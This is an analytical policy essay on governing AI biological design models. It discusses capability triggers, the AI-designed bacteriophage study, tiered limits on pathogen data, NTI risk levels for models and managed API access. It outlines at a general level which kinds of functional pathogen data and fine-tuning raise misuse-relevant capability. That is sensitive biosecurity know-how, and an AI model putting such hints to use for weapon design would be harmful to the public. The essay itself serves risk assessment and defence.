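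Protein structure is an unusually favourable case, however, because scientists can directly measure a protein's shape, which is exactly what the model has to predict. The harm a virus does depends on many of its features at once, and on the host. The National Academies committee illustrated the difference with the virus that causes COVID-19. By late 2024, a public repository held more than 15 million genomes of the virus, but scientists had measured how the variants behave for only a small fraction of them. Because such measurements are scarce, both of the committee's dataset examples involve sequences linked to information about illness or spread.

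Linked data may not be enough either. Researchers who develop gene therapies have relatively large datasets on a family of viruses that cannot replicate by themselves, including which human cells each variant enters. They still can't reliably design a variant for a new type of cell without repeated rounds of laboratory testing. A trigger based on data could therefore go off years before any capability follows. One false alarm would do little harm, but officials might stop paying attention after several.

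It is also unclear how much data should count as a warning. The National Academies committee acknowledged that no method exists for working out how much data a model needs. An agency could guess at a threshold, or it could keep testing models to see what they have learned. Testing is more reliable, but it may detect a capability only after a model has it, too late for the early warning that watching the data is meant to provide.

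### Capabilities without a new dataset

A model can improve while the available data stay the same. The committee cited the scaling hypothesis, which holds that performance improves with model size and computing power as well as dataset size. Researchers can also generate data by simulation or combine existing small datasets, which the committee encouraged for beneficial research. A combined dataset could be hard to detect, because each part may have been public for years and only one team may have the whole.

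The bacteriophage study showed a capability that arrived without the kind of warning the committee had in mind. King and colleagues report that the models learned from existing genomes, including those of more than two million bacteriophages. Nobody first had to link viral sequences to virulence or to the spread of disease, so neither of the committee's dataset examples would have applied. The committee had said it knew of no data for training a model to design a virus from scratch. The preprint appeared only six months after the report, so data good enough to design working bacteriophage variants almost certainly existed already when the report came out.

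A defender of the committee's argument could reply that bacteriophages are an easy case. Their genomes can be very short, a great many are available, and the designs only had to work in a laboratory bacterium. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist at Pompeu Fabra University, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* that it was unclear whether the method would ever make a leap in efficiency, because the data available to genome models are limited and will remain so.

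This is a good defence for the viruses that matter most, because a genome sequence does not come with data on how sick the virus makes people or how easily it spreads, and someone would have to collect those data. But it does not support the general rule that new data come before new capabilities. Producing a virus that replicates is a different capability from producing one that spreads among people, and new data are probably a useful warning only for the second.

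The National Academies committee partly allowed for this by including models among its examples in Recommendation 2. In another chapter, it listed four developments to monitor: highly accurate prediction of transmissibility and disease, AI design of fully replicating infectious agents, designs that no longer need even minimal laboratory testing, and better automated laboratories. Automated laboratories could improve without any new data about pathogens, but they are not among the examples, so an agency that followed only the examples would miss them.

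### Who would notice a private dataset

The strategy also assumes that the government will learn about the data. The National Academies committee used "biological data" to mean publicly available data, and it worked entirely from unclassified sources. Its finding that suitable data are scarce is therefore little evidence of what companies or states hold privately. A vaccine company might have much better measurements of the viruses it studies than any public database, and a state weapons programme would keep its data secret.

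Recommendation 2 does not require anyone to report a dataset. Federal agencies would know about data they had funded, and could ask grant applicants to declare any dataset that resembled one of the examples. Journals would see a dataset when researchers tried to publish it. The Department of Defense is presumably better placed than a civilian institute to learn of secret work abroad, which may be one reason to give it a leading role. These channels would not reliably reveal a dataset that a company had funded itself and kept private.

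Models are somewhat easier to notice, because developers usually want people to use them or at least read about them. But an announcement can come late: when the bacteriophage preprint appeared, the researchers had already grown the phages in the laboratory. Officials who learned of the work from the preprint would have started their assessment after the capability existed. By then they could have done little about access to the tools, because Evo 2, one of the two models in the study, is openly available, according to Gavi.

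### Did the bacteriophages meet the condition?

The committee's last example is a model that "could predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning a new virus that can copy itself inside a host cell. The bacteriophage study by King and colleagues is the obvious test of this condition. They generated thousands of candidate genomes, using a well-studied natural phage as a template. They managed to build 285 of the designs, Xinhua reported, and 16 produced phages that reproduced and killed bacteria. These phages pose no danger to people.

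The study arguably met the condition. A bacteriophage is a virus, and the condition makes no exception for viruses that are harmless to humans. The 16 phages replicated, and some outcompeted the natural phage. They were also new. According to Financial Express' *Scientists design AI viruses unknown in nature*, some had 67 to 392 mutations compared with their closest natural relative, and one was different enough that it might count as a new species. Scientists have long been able to manufacture known viral genomes, but The New York Times (2026) judged that this study went well beyond duplicating viral genes.

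The "predictably" condition is harder to meet, since only about 5.6% of the designs worked. But if each design had an independent 5.6% chance of working, a batch of 50 would contain at least one working phage about 94% of the time. A team able to test a few dozen designs could then expect to get a working virus without knowing in advance which design would succeed.

**The case that it did not.** On a stricter reading, "predictably" means that a model's designs can be trusted before anyone tests them, and these clearly could not be. Simon Jackson, who leads a phage therapy group at Waikato University, told the Science Media Centre that half of the working phages had picked up mutations, which suggests that natural evolution had helped improve the designs. The designs are also less novel because they were based on a template. The National Academies committee distinguished design without any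 existing example from design based on a single reference, and the bacteriophage work was closer to the latter. The preprint's title described the phages as "novel", but the title in *Science* omits the word.

The amount of uplift is also uncertain. A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for open peer review, praised the laboratory work but said the lack of explicit baselines made it hard to tell how much of the advance was due to the model. Samuel King, the study's first author, told Live Science in *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses* that the method takes a lot of expertise and time and does not currently lower the barrier to more dangerous uses. He said that someone who wanted to build a deadly virus would probably find older methods easier, though he has an interest in saying this. García Ojalvo, who was not involved in the study, said only that he thought the risk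 was lower than with the traditional large language models behind chatbots, because researchers have to test the designed genomes one by one.

The broader reading is better for deciding whether to look into a case, because meeting the condition leads only to an assessment. An unnecessary assessment takes up some experts' time, but missing a necessary one could have far worse consequences. Most arguments for the stricter reading concern what the assessment would find. Under the four factors, the assessors would probably conclude that this work poses little danger, since the phages cannot infect people and producing them took a skilled laboratory. The developers had also excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data. The assessors might reach a different conclusion about a later model. Patrick Cai, a synthetic biologist at the University of Manchester, told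 the Science Media Centre that the next challenge is to apply these methods to much larger and more complex genomes.

If almost every new genome model met the condition, however, the agencies would soon be assessing all of them as a matter of routine. To prevent that, they would need a more precise threshold that states what share of designs must work, how far a design must differ from any natural virus, whether a template is allowed, and which hosts count.

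## Limits on pathogen data before training

The National Academies' committee wanted officials to treat new data as an early warning. Other researchers want to control who can obtain the most sensitive data. More than 100 of them endorsed this approach at a conference for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting, and two papers have since described how the controls might work.

The law professor Doni Bloomfield and colleagues published *Biological data governance in an age of AI* in *Science* on 5 February 2026. According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary, the paper sorts datasets into five tiers by how much they could add to a model's dangerous abilities. A related paper by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), lists what belongs in each tier and proposes a regulator to enforce the limits.

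### The case for acting before a model exists

Bloomfield and colleagues start from the claim that a model's abilities depend closely on its training data. Code and computing power are now easy to obtain, but measurements of what a virus does must come from a laboratory with money and trained staff. In *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, a co-author of both papers, said that the strictest controls would affect perhaps dozens of laboratories, or fewer.

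She also gave a practical reason. The group thought that controls on models would be very hard to introduce because academic developers build on each other's open models. Controls on data could leave most models open, because a developer has less reason to withhold a model's weights if only vetted researchers can get the data needed to retrain it for harm. That should appeal to the protein designers, who want openness to be the default.

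Rules would also have to take effect before new data are published, because nobody can recall a dataset after strangers have downloaded it. Pannu expects governments and foundations to spend heavily on new biological data. The White House's Genesis Mission, for example, aims to train AI on very large scientific datasets, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

The argument for limiting pathogen data will weaken if the data become cheap to produce. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* describes the need for functional data (measurements of what biological sequences do) as a current barrier to better models, but adds that automated laboratories can do a growing share of the work of producing them. A group that could make its own data would not need anyone's permission. But Pannu worries mainly about small groups and lone actors, and she thinks even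 minor barriers would make a difference to people who can now download such data anonymously.

### What places a dataset in a tier

Bloomfield and colleagues call their tiers Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), after laboratory biosafety levels, although the numbers do not correspond. A dataset's tier depends on which viruses it covers and what a model could learn about them. Each higher tier adds controls to those of the tier below.

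| Tier | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Registered users, whose activity the host logs |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, crossing from animals to people and evading detection, in viral families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with an accredited identity |
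| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to medical countermeasures, in viral families likely to infect people | Users with approval for a particular purpose, working in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | Transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion beyond that of known natural strains, in viral families likely to cause human pandemics | Users who have passed screening in advance, under the closest monitoring |

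All the restricted tiers concern viruses. Data on toxins stay in BDL-0, even though the National Academies' committee found that AI could already design toxins. This fits the aim of preventing pandemics, since a toxin cannot spread from person to person. Data on bacteriophages also stay open, so the tiers would not have restricted the phage genomes used for the 2025 designs.

The limits would apply only to data that scientists produce in future. Pannu said that removing existing data from the internet would take a herculean effort and probably not be worth it. Restricting new sequences may well change little, except for newly discovered viruses, because public archives already hold so many viral genomes. Functional data are much scarcer, so limits on new functional data could still make a difference.

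The tiers therefore rest on the assumption that dangerous abilities require functional data. Bloomfield and colleagues find this plausible because a genome alone does not show how a virus behaves in its host. But they acknowledge that some models, including those in the bacteriophage study, are trained only on sequences. They would revise the tiers if such models generalised well enough.

### How much data the tiers would restrict

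When an interviewer suggested that 99% of biological data would stay open, Pannu called this "a pretty good guess", but said there were no numbers to base it on because nobody tracks such datasets.

The percentage would be a poor measure of the burden on research anyway. Most biological data are raw sequences, which run to petabytes, while the protein structures behind AlphaFold take up less than a terabyte, by Pannu's estimate. A restricted 1% could include much of the data virologists find most useful. Read literally, BDL-1 also covers every new genome of a virus that infects a plant or an animal. The controls at that level are light, but they would affect people who study crop diseases or track influenza. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports the World Health Organization's view that sharing pathogen genomes is crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics, which is a good reason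 not to make BDL-1 stricter.

### Who would decide, and who would be outside the rules

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. A lead scientist would classify a dataset before collecting it, and an institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The Board itself would review the most worrying kinds of experiment, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would cover private laboratories as well as those with federal grants. If Congress did not act quickly, NIH could introduce a first version for the researchers it funds.

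The authors criticise earlier US policy for making scientists judge whether an outcome is "reasonably anticipated", a standard they consider too vague. Their own tier definitions use the same phrase, though they expect the Board to replace it with lists of viral families, data types and quantities. Until the Board does so, two committees could easily put the same dataset in different tiers.

For data in the top two tiers, scientists would use a trusted research environment, where they send their code to the data and can take away only results that the host has checked. England's OpenSAFELY works this way with patient records. Nobody has shown that the approach works for training large AI models, which would need a lot of secure computing power. Under the proposal, Congress would fund a shared platform so that small laboratories could comply. The host would also have to keep the weights of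 any model trained on the most hazardous data, since releasing them could reveal much of what the restriction was meant to protect.

A US board would have no authority over laboratories abroad. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their scheme can last only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules. The summary of the podcast *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026) states that most data in the high tiers come from the United States, but gives no figures. If that is right, American rules would have a large effect even before other countries joined. War on the Rocks notes that China regularly imports data from US public repositories. Closing part of those repositories might encourage other governments to build their own. Pannu hopes that other governments will see controls as in their interest, because a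 state that released a pandemic virus would struggle to protect its own population.

### The National Academies' case for public data

The National Academies' committee put the emphasis almost the other way round. Its three recommendations on data ask the US government to produce more of it and make it easier to use:

- **Recommendation 3-1:** federal research funders should pay for publicly available datasets suited to AI, for partnerships with companies to generate training data, and for advanced biological models.
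- **Recommendation 3-2:** agencies should treat biological databases as strategic assets, record where the data came from, and support the long-term curation of high-quality, publicly accessible data.
- **Recommendation 3-3:** the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers computing power and data, should explore central repositories for training models. A dedicated organisation would eventually be needed to look after the data.

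The committee reasoned that better models will need more data because nobody knows the underlying rules of biology the way programmers know the rules of chess. Its recommendations would make good data less scarce for everyone, but *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on the committee's report, calls the present scarcity reassuring for biosecurity because it keeps some dangerous capabilities out of reach.

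The National Academies committee also doubted that anyone could separate dangerous data from useful data, because it is hard to tell which features of the training data lead a neural network to a given prediction. Nobody can therefore identify in advance the data points whose removal would stop a model from predicting greater virulence but still let it predict that a vaccine is harmless. The main alternative is to exclude large amounts of data, which the committee considered impractical and more likely to hinder research.

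This is a strong argument against excluding data from all training, but a weaker one against controlling access, because approved researchers could still train models on everything under the tiers. The committee noted that data can meet accepted standards of good management without being open to all, and described two ways NIH already restricts access to human genetic data. In the older system, a panel made up only of federal employees decides on each request, an arrangement many researchers disliked. In the newer one, the All of Us Research Program, users qualify through training and an agreement with their institution, then analyse the data in a protected workspace.

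The committee warned that All of Us might be a poor template for AI because users cannot take a trained model out of the workspace. But it saw the programme as a good example of how to keep a whole project, from the data to the finished tool, in a controlled environment. The top tiers would work in much the same way. Michael Imperiale, who co-chaired the committee, is working on the tiers with some of the people who proposed them.

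### One dataset under both proposals

Suppose a federally funded laboratory plans to test hundreds of variants of a respiratory virus, measuring how severe a disease each one causes and how well it evades antibodies. Vaccine developers would want the results, and so might someone trying to make the virus more dangerous.

Both groups would want the laboratory to record its methods carefully and use a standard format, and both would accept public money and a central repository. Good records of where the data came from would also make restricted data easier to trace. The groups disagree about who may download the resulting data. Recommendation 3-1 favours publishing it. The tiers would place it in BDL-3 if the virus belongs to a family likely to infect people, or in BDL-4 if the family could cause a pandemic and some variants are worse than known natural strains.

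Under the if-then strategy of the National Academies' committee, the dataset could well meet the first condition, and officials would then evaluate what models could do with it. But if the laboratory had already published the data, it would be too late to restrict them after a worrying result. An agency could avoid this by keeping the dataset in a secure environment, training a test model on it, and publishing the data only if the capability uplift was small. The few datasets that met the first condition would have to pass this test before publication, and the rest would face no new limits.

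Several people have argued for both investing in biological data and restricting access to it. Guerra, a member of a RAND team studying AI and biosecurity, called for "big moonshot projects and biodata factories" with tiered access to the most sensitive datasets, in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, proposes managed access as part of a remedy for fragmented American data, including pathogen data. *AI and the Future of Medical Countermeasures to Protect Against Biological Threats* suggests that US national laboratories could host model training on sensitive datasets.

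Such arrangements would settle most of the conflict for established researchers, but not for developers of open models. A vaccine company with approval could train a model on the restricted data but could not publish the weights. A researcher without approval would get neither the data nor the model. These restrictions are easiest to justify for data that are unusually dangerous and have few legitimate users, which describes BDL-4 better than BDL-1.

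### When one developer leaves data out

A developer can also voluntarily leave data out of a model's training set, as the developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 did with data on certain viruses. This has little effect on other researchers, who can still use the data, but it also affects only that developer's model. Restricting a dataset for everyone would affect every later model, including those of careless developers, but would also hinder everyone who needs the data.

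Leaving data out reduces what a model can do. When EvolutionaryScale compared versions of ESM3, the one trained without viral proteins did noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses. Evo 2, which was trained without data on viruses that infect people, performed poorly on them. Pannu, who worked on excluding the data, described the model's performance on these viruses as effectively random, although the team had no unfiltered version for comparison.

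The most systematic evidence comes from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), which tested models of different sizes after removing all viral proteins from their training data. The models became substantially worse at filling in missing amino acids in viral proteins. The larger models also became substantially worse at predicting which parts of a folded viral protein touch and what effects mutations have. The effect grew with model size, but performance on other proteins largely held up. This suggests that the National Academies' committee was too pessimistic about how much excluding a large block of data would harm a model, at least for developers whose work does not involve viruses. The models would still be worse at the predictions that matter most to vaccine researchers.

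The same study concluded that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself. If the weights are public and the missing data are available, someone else can train the model on those data. Some of the researchers behind the tiers had already found that further training on viruses that infect people improved Evo 2's performance on those viruses. Excluding data therefore works best when the data are hard to get, which is a good argument for combining exclusion with limits on access.

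The study also found some support for such limits. The models needed data from a family of viruses to become proficient with it and did not readily generalise from other families, so a model might struggle to make up for a restricted dataset by learning from related viruses. However, the tests measured prediction rather than the design of working viruses, and the largest model had 3 billion parameters (learned weights). Some experts cited in *Responsible AI in biotechnology* doubt that excluding pathogen data would do much to limit dangerous capabilities, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data.

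Pannu told Axios that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data to exclude, so they have to guess. The tiers could help developers decide even without government enforcement.

### Vaccine research and outbreaks

The top tiers would restrict some of the data that vaccine developers need most. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), another University of Virginia commentary, considers how such controls would have affected the response in early 2020. Much of the early research on how mutations affected the virus might have fallen into BDL-3 or BDL-4. Scientists shared the first genome on 10 January, and vaccine makers were using laboratory data to choose their candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

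Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. The commentary points out that a panel in January 2020 would have had to decide this before anyone knew how far the virus would spread. A simple remedy would be to leave data on a newly detected human virus open until the Board decided otherwise.

The exception would not help with research done between outbreaks. Pannu credits earlier work on the original SARS virus with showing vaccine designers which protein to target. Similar work today on a virus that is not spreading could stay restricted, so the speed of ordinary approvals may matter more than the exception. She also points out that designing the COVID-19 vaccine was quick compared with testing and distributing it. A delay of a few days would have mattered relatively little, but NIH committees can take months to decide on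 requests for human genetic data.

Lifting a restriction is also irreversible, because data that scientists share during an outbreak will stay public afterwards. These data describe a virus that scientists now know can spread among people. Sharing them is probably still right when laboratories around the world are working on a vaccine, but any later control will then depend on the people who release the models, run the APIs and make the DNA.

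## Risk levels for biological models

Before releasing a model or offering it through an API, a developer has to judge how dangerous it is. The protein designers asked each other to limit access to models with "meaningful" risks but did not define the word. Carter and Butchello propose a scale from level 1 (very low) to level 4 (high), based on the extent of a model's misuse-relevant capabilities. These are abilities that could contribute to a biological weapon, whatever the developer intended. The level determines how closely someone should check the model's users, and anyone may have a level 1 model.

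### How a developer assigns a level

The developer first finds the model's category. There are eight:

- viral vector design (vectors are viruses that scientists modify to carry genes into cells)
- protein engineering
- small biomolecule design
- genetic modification and genome design
- prediction of pathogen properties
- prediction of interactions between a pathogen and its host
- immune system modelling and vaccine design
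- experimental design, simulation and automation

The category indicates little about risk, since most vaccine research would fall into one of the eight. But Carter and Butchello list one to three misuse scenarios for each category, and the developer has to consider how far the model could help someone carry them out. The more the model could contribute to any scenario, the higher its risk level should be. Some of the scenarios involve toxins, which the proposed limits on pathogen data don't cover.

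Three further factors can raise the level. The first is new experimental data. Good data are scarce, so a model trained or validated on measurements that nobody else has may have unique abilities. Carter and Butchello are most concerned about new pathogen data that a developer generates on a large scale, or in repeated rounds that feed back into the model. They also suggest a higher level for a model that can produce working designs very different from anything in nature, especially if laboratory tests have confirmed that such designs work. The last factor is generality, the ability to make designs or predictions for a wide range of organisms.

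Carter and Butchello don't say how much each factor counts, or how many it takes to move a model up a level. Their examples are the best guide:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 4 (high) | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on what different variants do |
| 3 (medium) | A model that designs variants of adeno-associated virus, a common vector in gene therapy, that can evade existing immunity. It is unlikely to work for other viruses |
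| 2 (low) | A foundation model (a broad model that others can adapt to many tasks) trained on diverse protein or genome sequences. It works across many domains of life, but nobody has validated it experimentally |
| 1 (very low) | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules |

The narrow gene therapy model ranks as riskier than the broad foundation model, so in these examples, at least, a specific worrying ability counts for more than breadth. The gene therapy model's developers have a good reason to want a vector that patients' immune systems don't recognise, but the ability to evade immunity is relevant to misuse regardless.

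Carter and Butchello want developers to consider a model's risk level before training it, so that a project likely to reach level 3 or 4 can plan for an API from the start. At that point, a developer knows the model's purpose and training data but can only guess how novel or reliable its designs will be. Because the first rating is a forecast, the developer should rate the model again after training.

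### The Global Risk Index

Carter and Butchello adapted the scenarios from the *Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and the research organisation RAND Europe published the index in September 2025. Zakaria (2026) outlines the method in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation for RAND Europe. The index team found 1,131 tools in the eight categories, developed in 76 countries, and selected 57 of the most advanced for assessment. It gave each a composite score based on its misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability.

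RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* sorted the tools into three groups by their scores. It rated 13 "Red", indicating high concern, and 15 "Amber", which called for case-by-case follow-up.

| Rating | Number of tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

The team chose the 57 models because they were at the frontier and did not score the other 1,074, so the 23% is not an estimate for biological models in general.

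The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) are fully open source, which means no one can control how they are used. It also cites a separate survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. However, availability is part of the score, so an open tool presumably needs less capability than a restricted one to be rated Red. Some of the link between high ratings and openness therefore comes from the scoring method.

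For the same reason, a Red rating does not correspond to level 4 on NTI's scale. If two developers had identical models and only one had published the weights, the index could rate the models differently, while NTI's method would give them the same level. NTI's level is meant to help a developer decide how to release a model, so it can't depend on that decision. Tiers designed to set priorities for governments can reasonably include availability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, bases its own risk tiers on capability, accessibility and the possible consequences of misuse, and describes them as a heuristic rather than a validated score.

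A developer can't look up how the team rated a similar model, either. In the hackathon paper *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) point out that the index does not name the tools assessed. They interpret this as a deliberate precaution, since a list of the most dangerous tools would also be useful to an attacker. They add that protein engineering has more items marked for immediate action than any other category.

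The ratings will go out of date quickly. According to Zakaria, most of the 57 tools had come out in the 18 months before the research. RAND is now developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which would use automated searches to find new tools and help experts decide which to review. It would publish summaries and share the detailed assessments with trusted government users. RAND does not appear to have published newer ratings yet.

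### Capability, likelihood and uplift

NTI's levels mainly measure capability, but Carter and Butchello stress that the risk also depends on how likely someone is to succeed in using the model to cause harm. The National Academies committee instead measures capability uplift, which also depends on what the person could do without the model.

For example, suppose a model accurately predicts how severe a disease each variant of a virus would cause. This is a serious misuse-relevant capability, but a user without a laboratory is very unlikely to cause harm with it. If an equally good model has been freely available for a year, the same capability provides little uplift even to someone with an excellent laboratory.

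The likelihood of misuse depends on the user as well as the model. RAND (2026) distinguishes between types of attackers in its announcement of a strategy against AI-enabled biological attacks. Cutting off materials and information might stop a lone individual with little expertise. A well-funded group or a state is harder to stop that way, but the risk of getting caught may deter it more. A single risk level for each model can't reflect this difference.

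Steph Guerra, who led the work on that strategy, said in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information out of a model is only one small step on a long path to an attack. She added that the risk along the whole path is very hard to test, so researchers rely on snapshots of parts of it. A sceptical paper, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), had raised a similar problem. It argued that confidently judging whether an AI model increases biological risk requires both a sound account of how it would do so and a robust way to test that account. It found that existing studies were often speculative or methodologically limited. AI has improved a great deal since then, but Guerra's remarks suggest that the testing problem remains.

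Uplift is easier to measure, in principle, because researchers can compare people who have an AI system with people who don't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes from controlled studies and benchmarks that AI systems can give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, but that larger studies need to confirm this. That conclusion is about AI systems in general, and experts are still divided on biological models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) cites some researchers who consider current biological models unlikely to add to real-world risk and others who think it highly likely that AI tools will help people develop chemical or biological weapons.

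NTI's scale partly accounts for uplift, because a model built on new data is more likely to offer something that existing tools do not. But a developer who reproduced a level 4 model that was already public would apparently have to rate the copy at level 4, and restricting the copy would protect very little. Rating every model by its uplift could fix this, but a series of small advances could then escape a high rating, as it could under the protein designers' statement. Rating by capability avoids that problem and is easier for developers, who know their own models much better than they know what an attacker could do without them.

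### A broad model without experimental validation

The level 2 example is the hardest to assess. Generality is supposed to raise a model's level, but NTI's example is highly general and gets a low rating. A foundation model is also hard to place in one category, since people might use it both to design genomes and to predict the properties of pathogens. Zakaria warns that fixed categories miss risks at the boundaries between them. The developer of a broad model would therefore have to check the scenarios for several categories.

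Carter and Butchello don't explain why they chose level 2. Presumably, an attacker can't rely much on a model that might do many things, none of them confirmed in a laboratory. But "not validated" describes what people know about a model, and an untested model could be just as capable as one that has passed every test. The rule also gives developers a reason not to test, because a developer who finds that a model's designs work may have to restrict access, while one who never tests them can stay at level 2.

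Validation is still worth taking into account, because someone who knows that a model's designs usually work needs fewer experiments to find a good one. A published test therefore makes the model more useful to an attacker. If the developer uses the laboratory results for further training, the model itself also improves.

The bacteriophage study by King and colleagues shows how quickly a model's risk level can change. Evo 2 was arguably close to NTI's level 2 example before the team used it in designing working viruses. The introduction to RAND's 2026 podcast episode *Biosecurity in the AI Era* called the experiment a powerful warning sign. Under NTI's factors, confirming novel designs in the laboratory may justify a higher level.

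However, the viruses in the study infect only bacteria, and Evo 2 performs poorly on viruses that infect people. Level 2 therefore still seems reasonable for Evo 2 as released, but it would be harder to defend for a version trained further on human viruses. That version is strictly a new model and should get its own rating, but the original developer would not assign it. A developer who plans to publish a broad model's weights should therefore rate the model according to what a competent user could turn it into. Carter and Butchello recognise that users can fine-tune an open model, but they do not include this among the factors that raise its risk level.

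Under NTI's criteria, a broad model's risk level would most clearly rise if it were trained on new laboratory data about what pathogens do, or if there were evidence that its more unusual designs work, particularly in organisms or molecules that can harm people. The new data would bring it closer to the level 4 example. Size alone would not raise its level, because the factors don't include the number of parameters or the computing power used in training.

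Connecting a model to other systems could also make it more dangerous, even if the model itself doesn't change. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that combining general AI systems with biological tools may create capabilities that are not apparent when evaluators test each one separately. Carter and Butchello say that models connected to laboratory robots may need additional oversight, and they include integrated workflows in their discussion of risk. But none of their three factors covers a model that a chatbot or AI agent can operate, even though this could reduce the expertise an attacker needs.

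Some researchers would be stricter about broad models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argues for putting one of them in a category that carries special obligations under the EU's AI Act. To support this, it maps what the ESM3 models can do onto the steps that lead to biological harm. This mapping is closer to a full risk assessment than NTI's procedure is, and it needs expertise that most developers do not have.

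### Assigning levels without an established method

Carter and Butchello call their guidance a starting point that developers and biosecurity experts should refine. They acknowledge that nobody has established best practices for evaluating misuse-relevant capabilities or assigning risk levels. A good assessment would require knowledge of how weapons programmes work and what holds them back, who might attempt an attack, and what other tools they could use. Many developers have neither this knowledge nor the money to hire people who have it, so the scale substitutes for a full assessment. Some well-funded developers have assessed their own models, but these ad hoc assessments do not transfer easily to others.

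In interviews that Carter and Butchello conducted for six case studies, one US national laboratory said it had arranged its own consultation with biosecurity experts because it knew of no established method for assessing risk. An international vaccine collaboration also reported that there was no systematic way to determine the risks of its data and models. The decision about access was easy in only one case. Another US national laboratory had built a detailed model of how epidemics would unfold in the United States, and its government sponsor told it to restrict access. The group believed the decision would have been much harder without that instruction.

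*Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead's post for the research organisation GovAI, proposes regular assessments based on published research instead of laboratory tests. Such assessments would be safer and cheaper, and outsiders could do them. But they would miss anything companies don't publish, and NTI reported in 2026 that biological data are increasingly proprietary, which could make the most powerful capabilities harder to see. A developer knows what data went into its own model, so self-assessment has an advantage on the first of NTI's factors, although the developer also has an interest in a low rating.

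RAND's planned observatory may make self-assessment more consistent. Developers would enter a model's characteristics and their release plans into its calculator, which would estimate the risk and suggest voluntary safeguards. RAND says the calculator will not serve as a safety certificate, and the results will only be as good as the information developers enter.

Developers could also publish the level they chose and their reasons, so that others with similar models could compare their own ratings. This would be fairly safe for levels 1 and 2. For level 4, an attacker would learn from a public rating which model to look for, so it would be better to share the reasoning privately with biosecurity experts and other developers.

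## Managed access for verified users

The risk level a developer assigns to a model determines who may have the model and in what form. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) suggested managed access as an alternative to making models either "fully open" or "fully closed". Carter and Butchello turned this suggestion into a table with two routes, in which a user either receives the full model (code, data and weights) or sends requests to it through an API.

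| Risk level | Who may hold the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable people with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Identifiable people with a relevant affiliation and a reason to use the model | Identifiable people with a relevant affiliation |
| 4 (high) | Identifiable people with a relevant affiliation and a specific project that needs the model | Identifiable people with a relevant affiliation and a reason to use the model |

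Only level 1 models would be fully open. When NTI announced the framework, its adviser Jaime Yassif said that managed access could be targeted at the most powerful models, but the table would also restrict less powerful ones. Evo 2, which anyone can download, would probably be at level 2, so people would have had to register to download its weights, though anyone could have used it through an API.

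### What an API changes

From level 2 upwards, using a model through an API requires the same checks as holding a full model one level lower. For example, a researcher who wants to query a level 4 model goes through the same checks as one who wants to download a level 3 model.

If someone given access to a model through an API turns out to be dishonest, the host can close the account and look up what the user asked for. A developer who has handed over the weights can't correct that mistake. A host can therefore accept knowing a little less about each user at the start.

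Several of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed said that even simple monitoring, such as counting a user's queries, can reveal unusual use. A host could ask heavy users for more information. It could also screen inputs and flag requests such as asking a general-purpose model for designs related to a high-risk pathogen. The host could then contact the user or refuse the request, and a few participants suggested involving law enforcement in serious cases. Some APIs let users fine-tune a model on their own data without seeing the weights, so the host would have to monitor fine-tuning too.

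Carter and Butchello don't explain why these safeguards justify easing access by exactly one level, and they acknowledge that many of the monitoring methods are underdeveloped. An API without monitoring still stops people from copying the model, but it gives them the same predictions, and a malicious user may need only a few. The table allows easier access through an API only "with appropriate oversight", so a host that never looks at its logs should arguably apply the checks for the full model.

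### Checking who the users are

As examples, Carter and Butchello suggest three sets of checks, each of which adds to the one before.

**Affiliation.** The developer or host runs an automated check on the user's email address or phone number and confirms that the user belongs to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in biological models. An institutional email address is the easiest evidence, but membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation can also count. If the institution is unfamiliar, the developer can look for its website. Many interviewees thought simple registration like this would reduce risk without burdening users much. GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus genomes, already requires something similar.

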